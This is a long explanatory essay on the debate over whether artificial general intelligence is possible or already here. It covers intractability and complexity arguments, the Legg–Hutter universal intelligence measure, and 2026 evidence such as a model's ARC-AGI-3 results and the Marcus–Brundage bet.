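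Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because they gave Dr. Ingenia perfect data and a low standard to meet. These concessions make the task easier, but requiring the method to work on arbitrary sources makes it harder, and nobody has shown that the concessions outweigh this requirement.

One possible way to repair the proof is to note that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, including a hash function, so some human behaviour would be as hard to learn as the proof requires. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become much easier if the examples include the written steps, and that the task is unnatural if they don't. No one could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, for example, and a machine that failed to do so would be no less human-like.

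Worst-case results have misled people about neural networks before. According to *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026), Blum and Rivest proved in 1992 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output can fit a given set of examples. Engineers now routinely train networks with billions of connections, because they don't need a method that works for every set of examples. The theorem is still useful as a warning that a good network can exist without any reliable way to find it. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, observed that AI and other advances were bringing most of the practical benefits people had expected from P = NP, while cryptographic codes remained secure. One would expect this if most of the problems people care about are easier than the worst case.

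Guerzhoy does not claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that no one has proved AGI inevitable, and accepts that engineers may never find a learner with the right built-in assumptions.

### Learning a language from text

Van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to language by itself, so language is a good case for checking it. Suppose each situation is a passage of English and each behaviour is the next word. If there are 50,000 words to choose from and only the word the writer used counts as human-like, a random guess has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being right. About one word in twenty of ordinary English is "the", so a program that always answers "the" is right about 2,500 times as often as chance, however long the passages are, and it passes Dr. Ingenia's test.

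The same trick works if each behaviour is a whole reply. People might answer "I'm not sure" to many questions, but they would almost never reply with a random string of letters. A useless program that always gives that answer can therefore pass the test, because human behaviour is so far from random. The sources that make Dr. Ingenia's problem intractable are those in which no fast learner can detect any pattern. Existing AI systems do meet this low standard for language, although van Rooij and colleagues write that they fail to.

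Learning to speak like an adult is much harder than beating chance, but children do it within a few years from a limited number of examples. If human cognition is computation, as assumed in the proof, a child's brain is a computer that learns a language from other people's behaviour. Children may succeed because their brains have helpful structure from birth. Machines can have helpful structure too, and the no-free-lunch theorem does not rule out machines that are very good at language.

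Sceptics have also predicted limits on what models can learn from text alone. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, recalls that Emily Bender and Alexander Koller wrote in 2020 that GPT-2 could not complete "Three plus five equals" and that, they would argue, no model trained only on text could. GPT-3 could do such sums the same year. Van Rooij and colleagues predicted more broadly that performance could not scale up from simple situations to complex ones, but language models have since learned to handle far longer and more varied requests. They also predicted that rigorous tests would keep finding errors no human would make. Such errors are compatible with intractability, but also with a system that needs better training.

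### The brain as a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith's book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* argues from the complexity of the brain rather than from a theorem about learning. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument as follows. The brain is a complex system. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behavior. Nobody can produce such a model of a complex system, so AGI is impossible, and so is a machine that surpasses humans.

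In the systems that Landgrebe and Smith call complex, averaging behaviour over time and space loses information, and what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. A conversation is like this, since a remark can refer to something said an hour ago. They argue that any approximate model of such a system will drift away from it exponentially fast. They count turbulence among the simplest complex systems, and no one can calculate its flows exactly.

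William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, objects that they infer "nobody ever could" from "we don't know how". They write that complex systems do not fit "any known type of mathematical model", which does not rule out unknown types. They compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would break established laws of physics, but they cite no law that AGI would break. They also compare their conclusion with Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing derived a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, but Rapaport finds no similar derivation in the book.

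Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection. They argue that the necessary mathematics would be a bigger advance than calculus, and that leaders in the field, including the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, ruled it out. Rapaport calls this an appeal to authority and notes that hunter-gatherers could not have foreseen calculus either. He adds that Thurner and colleagues, whose textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite for their account of complex systems, describe such systems as "algorithmic" and reject the view that they are incomprehensible.

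Rapaport's more important objection is that AGI doesn't require an exact emulation. He distinguishes simulating a system, which means producing the same outputs from the same inputs, from emulating it, which means also going through the same internal steps. An emulation would have to copy a particular person's brain, because there is no generic one. An AGI would only have to perform somewhere within the range of human ability, and imperfect models may be enough for that. People get by with very incomplete models of a complex world, and Rapaport argues that they have to, because anyone who attended to every detail would be unable to act.

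This also weakens the point about exponential drift. Two people with almost identical brains would soon have different thoughts, but both would still be thinking. A weather model that is wrong about next month can still simulate realistic weather. Similarly, a model of a brain could fail to predict what the person it copies will say next and still say something intelligent.

Landgrebe and Smith also predicted that it would be impossible "to even begin to collect" enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Rapaport noted in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably could already respond this way, though he denied that it understood what it was saying. Its developers did not need examples of every possible conversation, because the network generalised from those it had. A language model can also use thousands of earlier words, not just the last step or two,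 when generating the next one.

*A third transition in science?* (2023) makes a related argument from biology. Organisms keep finding new uses for things, and the article argues that mathematics based on set theory cannot capture these uses. It concludes that organisms are not universal Turing machines and that this rules out general AI. It adds that a formal proof is probably impossible, because the proof would have to use the same mathematics whose limits it is meant to establish. But a machine might still discover a new use for a screwdriver when it needs one, as people do, even if nobody can list every use in advance.

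### Whether makers must understand what they make

Landgrebe and Smith's argument assumes that nobody can build a mind without first having a predictive model of it. Natural selection is a counterexample, because it produced human minds without such a model. Guerzhoy uses evolution against intractability arguments in general. He reasons that if producing beings with language is intractable, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He would sooner believe that P = NP.

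Intractability concerns how the resources needed to solve a problem grow as the problem gets larger. Evolution's single success in producing human minds, with a whole planet and billions of years available, is compatible with any rate of growth. Evolution also did not work from recordings of human behaviour, as Dr. Ingenia does. Its success is good evidence that a mind can arise without a designer who understands it, but weak evidence about the resources needed to build one.

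Selective breeding is a less demanding process. Farmers bred dogs that herd sheep long before anyone knew about genes, because they could recognise good herding and choose which dogs had puppies. But the farmers only had to modify minds that the animals already had.

Neural networks are closer to the case in dispute. Engineers choose the data, the score to improve and the rule for adjusting the connections. Training then produces a program that nobody wrote, and even its makers often cannot explain how it works. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Aircraft designers did have to understand lift and control, however. Makers need to know something about their method and how to recognise success, but they don't need a full theory of the product.

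These cases count more against Landgrebe and Smith than against van Rooij and colleagues, whose engineer, Dr. Ingenia, does not need to understand the mind. Dr. Ingenia's obstacle is the time the search would take.

Understanding matters more when people want guarantees. Landgrebe and Smith argue that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which nobody can have where complex systems are involved. Rapaport answers that human drivers don't offer it either, and that people should compare the total numbers of serious accidents. His standard is reasonable for cars, because regulators can count crashes. It would be harder to apply to a machine whose worst possible failure had never happened.

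Van Rooij and colleagues also consider the reverse question, whether building a mind would explain it. They call the view that it would "makeism", and reject it mainly because they think no one can build a mind. Trained networks provide a reason to reject it that doesn't depend on their theorem, since engineers have already built systems they cannot explain. Van Rooij and colleagues also point out that many different procedures can sort a list, so the sorted list doesn't show which one a computer used. Likewise, a machine that talked exactly like a person could work quite differently inside.

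### Human-like minds and general capability

Both arguments are about human-like minds, which most definitions of AGI do not require. Dr. Ingenia's program succeeds only when it does something a human might do in the same situation. A chess program that found brilliant moves no human would play would fail this test, and so would a machine that cured diseases by methods no doctor would think of. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as systems that do better than people at valuable work, however human they seem.

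Van Rooij and colleagues could change the test to require correct behaviour instead of human behaviour. The theorem would still hold for arbitrary tasks, but Guerzhoy's objection would apply again, because the tasks people want machines to do are not arbitrary. The researchers would have to show that those particular tasks are intractable to learn.

Landgrebe and Smith address general capability by arguing that no machine could replace people at complex tasks in natural environments. Their argument rests on the premise that only an emulation of the human mind could do so. Rapaport rejects that premise and cites John McCarthy, who reportedly said he cared about intelligence and not about biology. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is stronger against plans to copy a particular person's brain into a computer, because the copy would have to think and act like that person as well as behave intelligently.

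## The case that general capability is a real and reachable target

A machine might have general capability, meaning competence that carries over to tasks it wasn't specifically built or trained for, even if nobody could build a human-like mind. Some defenders of this goal have tried to define general capability exactly, so that critics can't dismiss it as meaningless. Others argue that the laws of physics allow it, or that language models already have it.

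### Measuring ability across all environments

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In its model, an agent (a person, an animal or a program) repeatedly acts on an environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward after each action. Animal psychologists reward their subjects with food because they cannot explain the task in words, and Legg and Hutter use rewards for the same reason.

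They define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), added up over every environment *μ* in *E*.

- Υ(*π*) is the score of the agent *π*.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in the environment *μ*, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in binary digits (bits) of the shortest program that describes it.
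- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, so Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. This follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Intelligence tests use the same principle: the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

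Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it excels in only one environment, which has a small weight, and is useless in the rest. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic program that records which actions earned rewards after each observation and usually repeats the best one. They don't know how a person would score. People would notice simple patterns, but much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and some learning algorithms might do comparably well. Legg and Hutter's definition does not mention humans, so it avoids the circularity that Goldfeder and colleagues complained about.

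To see how the score works, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. A specialist gets the full reward in the first and nothing in the others, while an all-rounder gets 0.6 in each.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | All-rounder's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 0.25 | 1 | 0.6 |
| B | 3 bits | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 5 bits | 0.03125 | 0 | 0.6 |
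| Weighted total | | | 0.25 | about 0.244 |

The specialist scores slightly higher. But if A had a complexity of 3 bits and B had 2, the specialist's score would fall to 0.125 and the all-rounder's would stay at 0.244, reversing the ranking even though neither agent had changed.

This can happen because the length of a program depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs it. Switching machines changes any complexity by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that lets one machine simulate the other. That amount hardly matters for a long piece of data. But the score uses complexity as an exponent, so a difference of ten bits can change a weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings could change, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine was simple.

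Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can drastically change an agent's score. They constructed a machine that puts most of the weight on an environment where an agent gets no more rewards once it departs from a chosen policy. If that policy is to do nothing, doing nothing gets almost the highest possible score. Hutter's own theoretical agent, AIXI, gets the highest score when it and the measure use the same machine, but can score close to zero when they use different ones. Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but know of no satisfactory way to pick out a natural one.

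*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) raises another problem. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of about 10^−301. Describing the practice of medicine surely takes far more than 1,000 bits, so a machine could become an excellent doctor with no noticeable change in its score.

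Nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence score exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating it by testing agents in a random sample of environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), by Legg and Joel Veness, addresses the problem of approximation and describes the original measure as unsuitable for testing real agents directly. To defend a definition that nobody can apply exactly, Legg and Hutter compare it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, though they can only ever check for some regularities.

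The measure does show that "general ability" can have a consistent meaning. It comes in degrees, and an agent can have more of it than another without being good at everything. But there is no single correct ranking, because somebody has to choose the weights. Anyone interested in human-level AGI could give most of the weight to tasks that people do. Hendrycks and colleagues do something similar with their ten areas of ability.

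### People as universal explainers

David Deutsch thinks general intelligence is a specific ability, which he calls thinking and defines as creating explanations. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in describing this as guessing and then criticising the guesses. Even to imitate someone cutting a groove in a piece of wood, an observer has to guess what the groove is for. Deutsch argues that anything that thinks must do so in fundamentally this way, and he would call any such thing a person, whether biological or artificial.

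David Deutsch concludes that humans and AGIs could understand the same things. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him why in the podcast episode *David Deutsch*, he divided the argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he argued that a brain can run any program that another computer can, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that technology could remove any disadvantage in those. Hassabis made a similar point about Turing machines when arguing against LeCun.

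The question about software is whether some explanations are permanently beyond people. Deutsch cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who thinks extraterrestrials might understand things humans never could, just as apes cannot understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch replies that even if such understanding needed a special part of the brain, that part would only receive and send signals. An artificial device could compute the same signals, so engineers could add one to a human brain.

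In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, Deutsch uses the same principle to argue that AGI is possible, because a computer can in principle emulate any physical object, including a brain, to any level of detail. He adds that AGI research had made no progress in six decades. The two claims are consistent because the argument establishes that a suitable program exists but gives no method for finding it. It is a reply to anyone who thinks minds are beyond computation, but not to van Rooij and colleagues, who assume that such a program exists and argue that the search would take too long.

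Patel objected that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans in a national literacy survey could not do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked how humans could be universal explainers if these people could not come up with the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that a problem affecting so many people must be a software problem. He said they could learn the skills if they wanted to enough, and compared them to someone who would like to speak Mandarin but not enough to study it.

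Patel then pointed out that the IQ scores of identical twins raised apart correlate at about 0.8, which suggests that genes or brains make a large difference. Deutsch answered that researchers might have missed some other cause, such as how adults treat a child between the ages of three and a half and four and a half. This is possible, but one could use the same answer against almost any evidence. The case for AGI doesn't depend on Deutsch's answer, because general capability exists even if only some people can explain new things in many fields.

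Deutsch does not think better narrow AI leads to AGI. Programmers improved chess engines by making them search fewer and fewer of the possible moves, always for the same goal. An AGI could also refuse to play, try for an amusing position, or invent another game. He therefore expects that AGI developers will have to stop training programs to meet a testable objective. Language models are evidence against part of this view, since training them to predict text, a fixed and testable objective, gave them a wide range of abilities. They are weaker evidence against his claim that an AGI must choose its own goals.

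SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch discussed the question with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, on 24 September 2025. Altman asked about a future model that solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with gravity, and could explain why it chose that problem and how it found the answer. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that Deutsch would find this convincing. The explanation matters to him because he thinks intelligence consists mainly of "choosing motivations". But a model might invent a plausible reason afterwards, as people sometimes do, so judges would also need a record of how it came to work on the problem.

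### Language models as the first general systems

In 2023 the AI researchers Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that AGI already existed. Their paper, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, compared that year's chatbots to ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now regard it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because users could program it for many kinds of calculation. They expected people to look back on the first large language models in the same way.

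"Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here" argues that leading language models were already general in five ways. They could discuss any topic people had written about online, and do many tasks, such as summarising and translating. Some could handle images and sound as well as text. They could use dozens of languages, and translate between pairs for which the training data contained no translations. They could also learn a new task from instructions or a few examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning. For example, a user could make up the word "equiantonyms" for opposites with the same number of letters and ask for examples.

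In-context learning matters most because it distinguishes a general system from a large collection of narrow ones. A system trained on a hundred tasks does only what its engineers planned, whereas users can give a language model tasks that no engineer thought of. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that the best models could competently do almost any information task that people can do, if someone can describe it in words and measure the results. These conditions exclude much of what people do, including physical skills and work whose quality is hard to measure.

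The comparison with ENIAC is also loose, because a computer is either programmable or not, and engineers can tell which by examining its design, whereas competence at new tasks varies by degree and nobody can determine it from a network's design. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves say that general intelligence is continuous and needs a scorecard with many dimensions, though they also describe a real break between narrow and general systems. These claims are compatible if the break is in the range of tasks users can ask for and the continuous part is how well the system does them.

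They divide criticisms of language models into two kinds. The first is that a real AGI must work in a particular way, for example by manipulating logical symbols, whatever its results. They reject such requirements because they think passing a good enough test should be sufficient. The second is a prediction that a method will not work, which a successful system would refute. In support of neural networks, they write that a network can learn to approximate any computable function from examples. This claim is too strong if it means learning in a feasible amount of time, as Guerzhoy's example of hash functions shows.

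Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, answered that people had been making breathless predictions about AGI for decades. He recalled that Minsky apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision could be solved in a summer. Past mistaken forecasts are a good reason to demand evidence, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing what existing systems did. Agüera y Arcas has since gone further, contending in an interview with the Poggio Lab at MIT that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of, and that language models are "the real thing".

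### The argument from behaviour

Chen and colleagues made the case again in *Nature* in February 2026, with newer models as evidence. They start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They look for breadth across fields such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and for real skill within each. According to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California San Diego, where all four researchers work, a system can qualify even if it makes mistakes and can't do some tasks. It also doesn't have to work like a brain or surpass humans. Individual people make mistakes and have gaps in their abilities too, so Chen and colleagues think it would be unfair to demand more of a machine.

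Their argument is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it accounts for the evidence better than its rivals do. People do not open each other's heads to check for understanding. They infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and become more confident as evidence accumulates. Chen and colleagues want people to judge machines in the same way, and they sort the evidence into three tiers:

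1. Turing-test level, which includes basic literacy and adequate conversation.
2. Expert level, which includes gold-medal performance in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields.
3. Superhuman level, which includes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They argue that the best language models had reached the first two tiers, and that no one requires a person to reach the third. As evidence for the first tier, Johnson cites a 2025 experiment by other researchers at the university, in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

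Much of the article answers objections. For each answer, the table adds a difficulty. Philosophers raised several of these difficulties in comments under Daily Nous' summary.

| Objection to language models | Answer of Chen and colleagues | Difficulty with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| They have no body. | People would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio. | Some cognitive tasks that humans do involve controlling a body, so the definition seems to include them. |
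| They don't set their own goals. | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked, but would still count as intelligent. | Setting new goals in unfamiliar situations may be part of being *generally* intelligent. |
| They have no model of the world. | Having one only means being able to say what would happen if things were different. | Someone who thinks understanding is more than giving correct answers will reject this standard. |
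| They need far more data than a child. | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took one year. | Under Chollet's definition, efficient learning is what intelligence consists of. |
| They state falsehoods with confidence. | People also have false memories and biases. | Experts can often tell which of their answers are uncertain. |

Limiting the definition to non-physical tasks, as Morris and colleagues do, easily answers the objection about bodies. The objections about goals and learning are harder to answer because they concern flexibility, which is a large part of what people mean by "general". Someone could accept that an oracle is intelligent and still doubt that it has general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026), a reply on a personal website, objects to a similar slip in the article from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", a term with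 its own history and several definitions.

Chen and colleagues assume that humans have general intelligence. They call the opposite view coherent and interesting, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. They therefore do not answer LeCun, and their conclusion is conditional. Chen told Johnson that if individual humans have general intelligence, current language models do too. LeCun could accept this and conclude that neither humans nor models have it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, also doubted that Turing would have made their assumption. Turing had a precise idea of a universal computer, but it is not clear that he would have applied it to intelligence.

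### Whether the mechanism matters

Quattrociocchi and colleagues replied that behaviour is poor evidence of what produces it. In a 1964 experiment, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs that contained people from those that didn't, and the pigeons could then sort new ones. Nobody concludes from this that pigeons can reason abstractly about people. In a newer study, Quattrociocchi and other researchers asked people and language models to rate the reliability of news sources. The ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers.

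The pigeon experiment is weaker evidence against language models than it first appears, because the pigeons showed only one skill. A system that shows thousands of skills, including some its makers never planned, is harder to explain as a collection of tricks. The study of news sources is a better objection, because it describes a difference in behaviour that could cause serious mistakes in medicine or law. But testers can find a difference in behaviour without looking inside the system, and developers can try to correct it.

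Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that AI systems still lack lasting goals and depend on people to set and check their tasks. They dismiss the first AI solutions to open problems in mathematics as mostly recombining known techniques, and note that some of those problems had stayed open because few people worked on them. They wrote this in early 2026, and AI systems have since solved famous problems that had not stayed open for lack of attention.

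They are only partly right to cite Legg and Hutter as an earlier and stricter standard. Legg and Hutter did require success in a wide range of environments, but their score is a weighted sum with no separate requirement for reliability, so an agent could fail badly in some environments and still score well.

Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a short letter to *Nature*, objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as equally mysterious black boxes. He argues that when people behave intelligently, there is no rival explanation, because nobody fully knows how the mind produces behaviour. But he thinks a language model's behaviour is sufficiently explained by the fact that engineers built it to predict the next piece of text. To establish AGI, he argues, one would have to show that a system's known mechanism cannot fully account for what it does.

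If neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the activity of nerve cells, humans would fail Vannacci's test, but nobody would conclude that they had never been intelligent. Knowing how engineers trained a model is also different from knowing how the trained model gets its answers. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the *Nature* article with three others, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful".

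Tim Maudlin's version of the objection is more modest. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that fruit grew on a plant, but a glance would no longer be enough if they knew that many people had been making convincing imitations. Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so imitation is a serious rival explanation for their human-like text. It is a worse explanation for correct answers to problems unlike anything in that writing, so performance on new problems is the best evidence for settling the matter.

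Most definitions of AGI describe general capability in terms of what a machine can do. The philosopher Edward Feser argues that a better simulation of thought never becomes thought, just as a better conjuring trick never becomes real magic. If he is right, a machine could pass every test without understanding anything. His objection therefore applies to claims about machine minds but not to claims about capability, since a correct proof is still correct if the machine that found it understood nothing.

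### Vague terms and packages of work

Chen and colleagues concede that "general intelligence" has no exact threshold, which makes the term vague but not incoherent. A vague term, such as "bald" or "adult", has clear cases as well as borderline ones, whereas an incoherent term, such as "the largest whole number", has no possible cases. AGI would be incoherent only if "general" meant unlimited.

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, compares aiming for AGI to driving to the San Francisco Bay Area. People disagree about which towns belong to the Bay Area, but a driver leaving New York knows to go west and knows that Nebraska isn't the destination. The exact boundary matters only near the end of the trip, or if money depends on which side of it the driver stops. Similarly, researchers in 1955 could aim for machines with much broader abilities without agreeing on a threshold. The threshold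 matters more now that some people think systems have reached it.

The comparison works only if progress toward one definition is roughly progress toward the others. Until recently it mostly was, because machines that learned more efficiently were also likely to do more kinds of work. But only Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a system learns, so it and OpenAI's can call for different research, and the term "AGI" alone doesn't specify which to pursue.

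Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks the concept of general intelligence is itself flawed. She compares it to phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed escaped from burning things. Phlogiston does not exist, and later chemistry explained burning better without it. Vallor argues that researchers can likewise explain more by studying separate capabilities. Statistics on AI systems' test scores can help show whether a general factor explains anything about those systems.

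The blog post *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* accepts much of Vallor's criticism but defends the goal by comparing AGI to a word processor. No science treats "word processing" as a single natural ability, and typewriters could already do part of it. People still know what a word processor is, because it took over a set of tasks that had employed many typists. It didn't have to do everything a secretary did in the 1960s to change the job completely. AGI would similarly be a machine, or a package of machines, that did enough intellectual work for employers to stop paying people to do it.

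This reading is close to what Gubrud meant by the term in 1997, so not every economic definition is a recent dilution of it. It also removes most of the conflict with Goldfeder and colleagues, who expect specialised systems to outperform a single general one. A company could sell a thousand specialised systems as one product, and its customers might not know or care how it divided the work.

On the economic reading, however, whether a machine counts as AGI depends on prices as well as abilities, because both affect whether employers replace people. The same machine might count when electricity is cheap and stop counting when it becomes expensive. According to the blog post, a bundle of human jobs also gives no basis for predicting what a superintelligence would be like. Someone who expects AGI to keep improving until it surpasses people at everything needs a separate argument that the bundled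 abilities will keep improving together.

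## What the AI systems of 2026 show about generality

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a language model that can also operate a computer, on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that people might eventually see the model as the arrival of AGI. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web (2026) pointed out that Huang had sold OpenAI the chips and was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built the data centre.

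Neither man said what he meant by AGI. Gary Marcus responded within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was sure there were trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

A week after the launch, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. It concluded that no test of AGI is generally accepted. For some of the proposed tests, including Turing's imitation game, the only evidence came from earlier GPT models. It also warned against crediting one system with the work of another. In the same month, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the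 equations of fluid flow, but a stronger internal model found the solution, and Astra only formalised and checked the proof. Which system did the work matters less to people who think of AGI as a package of machines that can replace intellectual workers.

### Learning unfamiliar games

Astra's most relevant result is on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that grew out of Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. Each environment is a small turn-based game without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules, guess the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, but in spring 2026 the best language models could solve almost none. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

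ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that used OpenAI's own tools. A harness is a program that sends the state of the game to the model and carries out the moves it chooses. In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra kept only the notes it wrote for itself. The OpenAI harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from earlier turns and condensed long conversations to fit the model's context window.

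ARC Prize ran both versions with different amounts of reasoning per move. In the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent. With memory preserved, it never fell below 96.7 per cent, even with reasoning switched off. So Astra's main difficulty in the standard harness was probably keeping track of what it had learned, rather than working out the rules. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness. But the people who took the test kept their memories between moves, so the harness that preserves memory may allow a fairer comparison with them.

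ARC Prize also compared how many actions Astra and humans needed to complete each level. It tested about 500 members of the public and took the median for those who completed the level. With its memory preserved, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected humans to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency. Goldfeder and colleagues likewise want to measure Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, their replacement for AGI, by speed in learning new skills.

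Even so, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said at the benchmark's launch that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI. The games are tidier than most of life, because they have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Counting actions also leaves out a model's training, which Chollet's definition takes into account.

The result does weaken a common criticism of language models, which LeCun repeated in January 2026, that they cannot build a world model that predicts the consequences of actions (Kahn 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). Astra kept notes on objects, coordinates and rules in its own shorthand. In a third set-up, where it could run code, it wrote one program to model the moving guards in a maze game and another to check its predictions against what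 happened. However, LeCun's main evidence is that nobody has a domestic robot, and these worlds are far simpler than the kitchen such a robot would work in.

### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024 Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed that success at eight of the ten tasks listed in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* would be strong evidence of generality. If AI systems manage eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity. If not, Brundage will give $20,000.

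| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient humans | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; translate published proofs into a form that a computer can check |

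The bet leaves out physical tasks. Developers may tailor a system to a task at moderate cost, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide the bet and may take months to do so.

Astra's results bear on two of the tasks. Its ARC-AGI-3 result is evidence that it can learn new games quickly, though commercial video games are much larger. AI systems have also turned several of their own proofs into computer-checkable form, but the bet would require a system to do this for 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. In January 2025, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance on the forecasting site Metaculus, in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, but that was long before any of these results.

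A system that did all six of the easier tasks would still need two from the last row to pass. Hardly any human could pass, so a machine that failed could still have the kind of general intelligence most people have. Forrester similarly objects that several of the tasks are closer to superintelligence than to AGI. A pass would be more informative than a failure, because a system that passed would be hard to dismiss as narrow.

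### One factor behind many scores

Researchers have looked for a general factor in language models, like the one in human test results, by treating each model as a person and each benchmark as a test. The usual method has four steps:

1. Record every model's score on every benchmark.
2. Rescale the scores so that each benchmark has the same average and the same spread.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks.
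4. Find the weighted sum of scores that varies most from one model to another, which statisticians call the first principal component.

This component stands for the general factor, and its share of the total variance measures how dominant the factor is. If every pair of *K* benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*, the share is (1 + (*K* − 1)*r*)/*K*. For five benchmarks, the share would be 84 per cent if the correlations were 0.8 and 20 per cent if the benchmarks were unrelated. Some studies instead use factor analysis, a related method that separates what the benchmarks share from what is specific to each.

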